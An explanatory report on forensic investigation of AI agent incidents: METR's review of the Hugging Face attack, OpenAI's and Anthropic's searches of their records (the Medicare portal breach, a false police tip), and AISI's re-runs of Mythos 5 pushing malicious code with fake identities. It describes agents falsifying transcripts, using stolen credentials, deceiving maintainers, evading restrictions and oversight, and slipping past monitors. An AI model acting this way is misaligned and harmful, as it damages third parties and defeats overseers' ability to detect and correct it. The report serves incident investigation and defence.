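The researchers therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often managed other agents. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use, or roughly $300 per transcript, and eventually raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also switched off the safety filters that had blocked some of the work. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with a provider and had turned to GLM-5.2 instead.

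The analysis agents searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to deceive humans. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could, but had little time to read the results of several searches, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

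METR is open about the errors it found:

- An agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the researchers took some time to notice.
- Another agent reported several differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The first search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether. A later search found at least 96 transcripts that contained them, but still missed some known cases.
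- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which between three and six were genuine.

Results also changed with the wording of the question. The final search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave around 50%.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

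GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigation. The researchers noticed no lies but doubt they would have caught every one. Having another developer's model repeat a sample of the searches would have provided some protection.

METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that time wasn't available. The dates on which agents first mentioned the board are fairly reliable because they come from simple text searches. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable because it depends on how many cases the model overlooked. Investigators could measure how often the model misses cases by inserting invented examples into copies of the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

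### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI drew on the researchers' work for its technical report, but the researchers did not see the report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. The accounts agree closely on the main events but differ on some points that affect how the evidence should be read.

| Subject | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main message board | Around 23:00 on 8 July | First entry at 16:01 on 8 July |
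| Agent shares Hugging Face credentials | Around 09:40 on 10 July; two credentials | 09:41 on 10 July; 14 credentials |
| First data read from a Hugging Face server | Around 04:40 on 11 July | 04:38 on 11 July |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server | Around 16:00 on 11 July | 16:07 on 11 July |
| Tampering with transcripts | Small falsified entries in about 7% | None of the observed attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors see |
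| Main reason for attacking Hugging Face | To learn how the test was scored | To find the solutions |

Three of the times match closely, which is some reassurance that the reconstructed times are accurate, although the researchers took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. Neither account explains why the numbers of credentials differ.

The seven-hour gap at the top of the table probably reflects different kinds of evidence. According to METR, the agent that founded the board discovered that it could create directories, made some test entries, and posted its first message to other agents seven hours later. The test entries and the message would both appear as new directories in a request log, but the transcript shows that the agent only later thought of using directories to communicate.

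The disagreement about tampering is harder to resolve. METR found the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, which it regarded as the real record. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or may not have counted small experiments. Investigators of later incidents should ask which logs a company means when it says nobody altered its records.

METR's explanation of the motive fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. But many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by other means. They hoped that material at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and the answers they already had would have passed.

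If the agents had mainly wanted solutions, they would have had little reason to keep going after the first day. Some may still have been looking for solutions, since the agents downloaded private files from a related test. The evidence for METR's explanation includes the agents' messages as well as their private reasoning. The agents used the messages to divide up work, which would have gone badly if the aims stated in them had been false.

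Hugging Face had correctly inferred from its side that the agents were trying to cheat. Only the transcripts and messages showed what kind of cheating the agents intended and that they were acting on a false belief.

OpenAI's report also covers events that the researchers were not allowed to investigate. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the same hacking test that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the board. The report adds that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has checked this claim.

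### The terms of access

The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled the incident. It also excluded the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

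A day before reaching this agreement, METR had published a list of what such investigations need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list included the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The researchers got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts for one week. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own staff, and their investigation did not cover training.

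OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations, so the rest are paraphrased or omitted. It also removed some figures and details of how it had trained the research model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

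Critics argued online that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI controlled access, scope and redactions, and it could decline to invite the same people again. Some also objected to using a model that had taken part in the attack. Several critics praised the researchers' work but criticized OpenAI's conditions.

METR had partly conceded the point in its report. It accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it says its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions on the seven questions. Cotra notes in a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the team started a week before the Black Hat talk, when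 much less was public.

The conditions seem to have limited what the researchers could ask more than what they could say. Their report contains findings that embarrass OpenAI and contradicts its account of the tampering. OpenAI gave them more data each time they showed that something was missing. But the seven questions did not cover the 27 June alert. OpenAI's staff had traced that alert to the message board but did not stop the test, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision.

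## Incidents found months later: the reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its stored records to find out what else its agents had done, and Anthropic searched its own records too. Both companies found agents that had misused other people's websites weeks or months earlier. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence of an attack but did not know whose agents were behind it. In the incidents in this section, the company running the agent told the affected organisation whose agent it was and what it had done. The organisation then had to find out whether it still had any records to check that account against.

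### What OpenAI searched

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company ran AI monitors over the reasoning, actions and final outputs of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI first improved the monitors' recall, the share of real cases they find, for the kinds of behaviour it had seen in July. This mainly helps find behaviour that someone has already described. The first set of transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's researchers had the same weakness.

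OpenAI also discloses that in late May, a month before the alert of 27 June, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access. The detection delay can therefore continue after someone has looked at the evidence, if nobody decides to investigate it.

The review is enormous. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, puts it at 50 petabytes of records and more than US$500,000 a day, which comes to about $15 million a month. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. For comparison, METR's researchers could eventually put 400 million tokens a minute through OpenAI's model. If the 50 petabytes were all plain text, at four bytes to a token, reading them at that rate would take

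50 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 4 ÷ (400 × 10⁶) ≈ 31 million minutes

or about 59 years. Much of the data is presumably something other than text, and OpenAI can run more computers than it lent to METR. Even so, it almost certainly has to filter the records first and read only what the filters select, so a case that the filters miss may stay hidden even though the transcript exists. OpenAI has described the review as ongoing and expects it to take significant time and resources, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

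OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These included Australian agencies. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.

Far fewer cases have become public in any detail. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers a batch published on 16 September, when OpenAI was also introducing a new way for staff to report safety problems. One of the six involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", so the reports are not limited to hacking. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI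 rated two of them "critical", yet it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

OpenAI's running page on the review groups the activity by type. The type determines where a victim might find a trace and how suspicious it would look. The table's second and third columns contain an analysis of typical websites.

| Kind of activity | Where the victim might find it | How it might look |
|---|---|---|
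| Bypassing access controls | Web server log | A successful request for a page that should need a login |
| Using exposed credentials | Sign-in log | An ordinary login by a real user |
| Query or command injection (sending text that the server runs as an instruction) | Web server log, if it keeps the whole request; database log | A long or oddly formed request |
| Access to runtime internals (the memory or settings of a running program) | Application log | An error, or a request for a diagnostic page |
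| "Agent spam" (posting material on someone else's site) | The post itself | A message from an unknown user |

Only the last kind normally leaves something that a website's owner would see without searching. The published summaries are also anonymised, which protects the victims, but an organisation that hasn't heard from OpenAI can't easily tell whether one is about its own site.

OpenAI notifies organisations on a rolling basis, starting with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a site. This order is reasonable for limiting damage, but organisations with milder cases wait longest and lose the most logs in the meantime. Outside researchers were also looking for incidents, and Nolan (2026) reported their findings in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* on 9 September, a week before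 OpenAI published its six cases.

Removing leaked data can also destroy evidence. On 25 September OpenAI said that some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that it was removing users' images that had ended up on hosting sites. Although the people in the images would want them gone quickly, an investigator would first want to save a copy of each page, with its address and upload time, because the hosting site may hold the only independent record of when the agent posted the image.

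### The Medicare portal

The best documented of these cases is a breach of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, a government agency, runs this website, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament in November.

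An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had been assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal. The last two dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
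|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
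| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date of the breach as 18 June. Both dates can be right, since 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was 6 p.m. on 18 June in UTC. If the portal's logs used Canberra time, an analyst who searched only 18 June would miss the breach.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. That added about 36 hours, a small part of the total delay. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

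According to the email, which Information Age quotes, the agent sent commands through the portal's public reporting page and got the server to execute them without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

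Services Australia could check some of this for itself. By 15 September its security team, with help from penetration testers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. That makes OpenAI's description of the method credible, but a test in September can't show what an agent read in June. The test file might be better evidence, because its creation time would confirm when the agent was there. Even if someone had since deleted the file from the server, a backup from late June might still contain it. Services Australia was repairing and strengthening the system while it investigated, so it would have needed to copy the server before changing it.

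On 24 September the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes him as saying that the data were aggregated statistics, that no individual's medical data had been accessed and that the system had "not been in any way compromised". The last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, because an outsider who can run instructions on a server and write a file to it has compromised it, even if little harm followed. The claim about individuals' data is more plausible and agrees with OpenAI's review, but confirming it independently would require records from the portal or proof that the server could not reach any patient data.

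A second Australian case took longer to emerge. In June, OpenAI agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI found this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. *The Guardian* attributed the gap between this disclosure and the Medicare one to the volume of data under review.

### What Anthropic searched

Anthropic's first published findings concerned models that had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes this to a misconfiguration. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an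 internal research model attacked other outside systems. Anthropic notified everyone affected. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved.

Cases this rare are hard to find. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 100,000 would still produce 4,810 false alarms from 481 million transcripts. A person or another model has to check each alarm, and setting the monitor to flag fewer transcripts risks missing real cases.

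These incidents were easier to reconstruct than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic, each involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. Investigators therefore did not have to work out which of 700 agents had done what. Anthropic relied largely on its own transcripts to conclude that Claude concealed nothing, but a victim's logs could test that conclusion. If Anthropic's record of the attacks on the company's website includes every request that reached the site, that part of the record is complete.

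Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another search, this one of recent internal pre-release evaluations. Automated monitors looked for badly configured sandboxes and for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should not be able to access. They found no escapes in evaluations that had used Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. They also found configuration errors that models had made use of, but none led to the compromise of an outside system. The limit to Anthropic's own tooling matters because a partner had built the evaluations in which models had already reached the internet. Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors runs in real time. When it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behaviour it recognises, this cuts the detection delay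 from months to seconds.

A search for escapes may miss an agent that misuses internet access it was allowed to have. Anthropic reported such conduct on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

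Three days earlier, Anthropic had told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). This is consistent with the October report, whose government cases concerned the United States. But the assurance depends on the monitors' recall. If they found 90% of real cases and there had been one Australian case, Anthropic would have had a one in ten chance of missing it.

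### The false tip in Philadelphia

In one of the American cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The two-month figure for Philadelphia combines the time Anthropic took to find the tip with the time it then took to tell the police, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic needed a faster search or a faster decision. The two delays can be distinguished in the Medicare case because the documents give separate dates for OpenAI's internal record and its email.

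The tip is unusually good evidence because it contains the agent's own words. The spam filter kept this false lead out of the investigation, but it may also have reduced how long the tip was kept. Many email services delete spam after 30 days, and a website's form may have a similar rule. If detectives had believed the tip, they would probably have put it in a case file and kept it for years.

Without Anthropic's help, the police would have had little chance of tracing the tip. The website's log might have contained a cloud provider's network address and the time of submission, which would show that a program, or a person using a cloud machine, had sent the tip. The police needed Anthropic's transcript to find out that Claude had written it during a particular run, and what task Claude was working on.

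### How long a record has to last

These dates can be turned into a condition. A record survives for an investigation only if

R > D + P

where R is its retention period, D is the detection delay, and P is the time needed to order its preservation once someone knows there is something to investigate. For a victim's records, D runs until the victim finds out. OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach in August did nothing to stop Services Australia's logs from expiring, so D was 84 days for Services Australia and at most 54 for OpenAI.

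The table applies the condition to some common lifetimes. It shows what default settings would have left, but Services Australia and the Philadelphia police may have kept their logs much longer. The Philadelphia column assumes a delay of 60 days.

| Record and common lifetime | Medicare entry expires | On 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the breach | On 11 September, when Services Australia saw the email | Philadelphia, after 60 days |
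|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes events, one hour | 19 June | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Apache web server log on Debian Linux, 14 days | 3 July | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Google Cloud data access log, 30 days | 19 July | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| AWS event history or Azure activity log, 90 days | 17 September | Present | Present for six more days | Present for about another month |
| Google Cloud administrative log, 400 days | 24 July 2027 | Present | Present | Present |

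The logs in the first three rows would have been lost even if OpenAI had notified Services Australia as soon as it documented the breach. Only longer retention or earlier detection would have saved them.

The 90-day logs show how much P can matter. If Services Australia had ordered preservation as soon as it saw the email, D + P would have been 84 days and the entries for 19 June would have survived. Waiting until its team had confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September would have made the total 88 days, leaving two to spare. Waiting until it first contacted OpenAI on 22 September would have made it 95 days, and the entries would have expired. An organisation that receives such a notice should therefore preserve its logs before checking whether the notice is true.

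In the New South Wales case, a 90-day log would no longer have covered the access when OpenAI discovered it on 29 September, regardless of what the victim did. Even if the agents had accessed the site on the last day of June, that would have been 91 days earlier.

The 90-day and 400-day logs, which last longest by default, are the least useful here because they are control-plane logs. They could help test OpenAI's statement that its agent did not set up continuing access to the Medicare portal. They would not normally show which files the agent read, because those requests went to the portal itself, and any record of them would be in its web server and application logs. With the 14-day setting, the record of the agent reading the files would have disappeared almost six weeks before OpenAI noted the breach.

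An operator could warn victims before it finishes its investigation. On 12 August OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a two-sentence message naming the portal and asking it to keep all logs from 18 and 19 June. If the logs were kept for 60 days, there would still have been six days before they were deleted. A warning like this may turn out to be a false alarm, and sending a hundred of them would worry a lot of people. But saving two days of logs costs most organisations very little, and they can delete the copies if the warning proves false.

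OpenAI could find the breach only because its own records of these runs had survived. After several months, the operator may hold the only detailed record of what its agent did to someone else. The victim can then ask for the relevant transcript, with exact times, but has little left to compare it with.

### Searching from outside

Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates cyber incidents, used public records to study agents' activity on the websites of 55 organisations. Such records, like those from the link shorteners in the Hugging Face case, can reveal sites that an operator has not yet named, and sometimes the exact address an agent requested.

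Part of the activity in Asymmetric Security's study used private accounts and a mailbox whose messages expired. Suppose an agent signs up for a website with a temporary email address and logs in through a confirmation link sent there. A public scan might preserve the sign-up page's URL, but the confirmation message expires, and only the account's user and the website can see the pages the agent opened after logging in. If those pages contained personal data, the public record would not show it.

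Asymmetric Security therefore could not exclude access to sensitive data. A public record might show a request for a file called report.csv without showing whether the server returned the file, an error or a login page. An investigator would need the website's log of its replies or the tool result in the agent's transcript to find out. The website's log is subject to the same condition as the Medicare portal's. If its entries were kept for 30 days, those for anything an agent did in June would have expired by the end of July.

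## The UK AI Security Institute test: running the agent again to find the cause

An investigator with a complete transcript may know what an agent did but not what led to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem in July 2026. It had operated the agent itself and still had the transcripts, so it reran the model hundreds of times from a point midway through the incident.

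AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safety filters for hacking were off. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and stopped every run within an hour.

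The worst attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Mythos 5 concluded that the simulated network got its software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and picked a project there whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press for approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add it again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

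An error in the test explains some of the unsanctioned actions. Some prompts mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route. But it also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left its GitHub account for others to use and later agents found it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but because of these problems, that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so on its own.

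### Reading, repeating and re-running

"Replaying" a run can mean several procedures, which answer different questions.

| Procedure | What the investigator does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Steps through the saved transcript without running the model | What the agent did and in what order |
| Exact repetition | Gives the same model the same inputs and gets the same output, token for token | That the record of inputs is complete |
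| Re-running | Starts many new runs from the same point, some with a change | How often the action recurs, and what makes it more or less common |

Even reading back a transcript can mislead an investigator. The summarised reasoning in the July transcript included a refusal to continue, but the agent continued. In AISI's full follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similar refusals in 15% to 45% of re-runs, depending on the model. They think the refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator who didn't know this might report that the agent had objected to its task.

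### Why a run rarely repeats exactly

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token. The output may still vary, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would work out (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked.

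Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open-weight Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a faster method, in which the server generates tokens the usual way, rechecks them with a fixed order of additions, and redoes any that differ. Only requests that need repeatable output have to go through the check.

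An operator has to turn on deterministic serving before the incident. If the original run used ordinary serving, reruns on a deterministic server will match each other but may not match the original. A match also becomes less likely as the run gets longer. If each reply had a 99% chance of matching the original, the chance of 300 matching in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The outside world changes too. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had contacted, so the same proposal would now get a different response. A newer version of a scanning tool might print one extra line, and the model would then be working from different text. Nor could anyone justify repeating the attack on a real maintainer.

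### AISI's re-runs

AISI's technical report on the incident, which Willison quotes, did not settle how far the model had recognised that its targets were real. If the model had attacked only because it did not know they were real, telling it so should have stopped it. AISI (2026) published its investigation of the causes on 23 October.

AISI's harness condensed long conversations into summaries. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas", then applied up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, including a note that the account was older than the exercise and a warning of "real-world consequences". The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while a second model without internet access simulated the tool results, using details from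 the original transcripts where it could.

For each model, the institute ran 25 trials at every even number of edits from zero to 16, for a total of 225. Preparing an attack counted as continuing it. The edits made no visible difference to Mythos 5, which continued the attack in all 25 trials even with all 16 edits in place. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut the number of trials in which it continued to three out of 25.

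The test applied the edits in random combinations, so the published rates show the effect of adding more information rather than the effect of any single fact. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, since all 16 edits together didn't stop it. The last addition comes closest to a single change, but it also repeated that the maintainers were real and told the agent to undo its earlier actions.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. They reveal less about why it chose him, because the re-runs start after the agent had created an account and posted a hidden instruction aimed at the maintainer's AI tools. XenoSpectrum's account of the two analyses suggests that the starting point matters, because recognising harm early reduced attacks, but once an attack had begun, it almost never stopped.

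Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet it attacked when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. For three of those five, the gap was slight or absent when the question was whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends on how the question is worded. An investigator who interviews an agent after an incident cannot rely on its answers to predict its behaviour.

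When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that he was part of the simulation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for that conclusion. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding tool as evidence, though many human programmers have one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although another model judged that the new tool results suggested he was real in 18 of 25 runs.

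Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to details of the training, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Such reasoning makes incidents harder to find. In a separate case, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

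### What 20 runs can support

AISI's main comparison was unusually clear. Suppose the delivery company re-runs the agent that deleted the furniture shop's invoices. The agent deletes them in 6 of 20 runs without the note that called the files copies, and in 9 of 20 with it. The table compares these invented results with AISI's. The intervals assume that the runs are independent.

| Condition | Harmful runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
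|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, no note | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| Invoices, with note | 9 of 20 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
| Mythos 5, 16 edits | 25 of 25 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| Mythos 5, 16 edits and "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 | 12% | 3% to 31% |

For the invoices, an approximate interval for the difference between the two rates is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.30

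So the note might have made deletion 45 percentage points more likely, or 15 points less likely. If someone split these 40 results at random into two groups of 20, the groups would differ by three or more harmful runs about half the time. The company can conclude that the agent sometimes deletes the files even without the note, but not that the note made any difference.

If the counts were 60 of 200 and 90 of 200, the interval for the difference would narrow to between 6 and 24 points, and the company could say with some confidence that the note mattered. It would need about 160 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. That many repeats are feasible when a run lasts minutes, but for a 34-hour run it is much more practical to start from a summary near the harmful act.

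### Did the newer models improve?

AISI also tested whether the July attack was specific to one situation. It built 100 simulated hacking tasks, each starting from a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
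| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, since an obstacle was the main reason the model held back. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher with more context. Mythos 5's 500 runs were five attempts at each of 100 tasks, so they are less informative than runs on 500 separate tasks would be.

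Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's analysis. The two organisations had shared findings, and they agree on the main facts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also examined the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. Anthropic considered the main case about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, but thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first.

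Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to newer Claude models attacking less, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI's caution seems right, because its data can't separate the two explanations. Looking only at runs where a newer model voiced no suspicion would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

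The size of the improvement is also uncertain. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, an earlier Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with its predecessor. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 is 0.3%. Both tests show a fall, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ a hundredfold, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario and on what counts as harmful. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

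### When the model suspects a simulation

A model may behave better than usual if it recognises an alignment test, or attack more freely if it thinks its targets are fake. In 89% of its runs on the 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not carry over to real systems. AISI therefore left the model out of the main results of the July re-runs.

The problem particularly complicates re-runs of this incident. In July, Mythos 5 noted that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but still wrongly treated the developers as part of the test. In the re-runs, the maintainer was simulated, so the same conclusion would have been correct, even if the model reached it for bad reasons. Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the re-runs, so suspecting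 a simulation probably doesn't explain why it kept attacking. AISI also notes that models sometimes mention simulations during real work, and advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model called its surroundings fake.

### From a rate to one past act

An investigator usually has to explain a single action, but even a precise rate only describes what a model tends to do. Suppose thousands of re-runs confirmed the invoice figures, with the agent deleting the files in 30% of runs without the note and 45% with it. Of every 45 deletions with the note present, about 30 would have been expected without it. If the note never discourages deletion, it made the difference in about a third of those deletions, but the rates can't show whether the real deletion was one of them. The transcript might show this, for example if the agent quoted the note just before deleting the files,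 though the agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence.

The argument is much stronger when the rates are far apart, such as nine in ten with the note and none without it, provided the re-runs resemble the original. Re-runs are often better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. AISI showed that 16 edits about the maintainer weren't enough to stop Mythos 5 from attacking, without needing to know exactly why it attacked.

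### What a re-run needs

| What to preserve | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A later version may behave differently; METR's researchers could not run the main model from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness and safety filters can all change the rate |
| Prompts, with the harness code that assembles and shortens them | One mistaken line made some of AISI's tasks look impossible |
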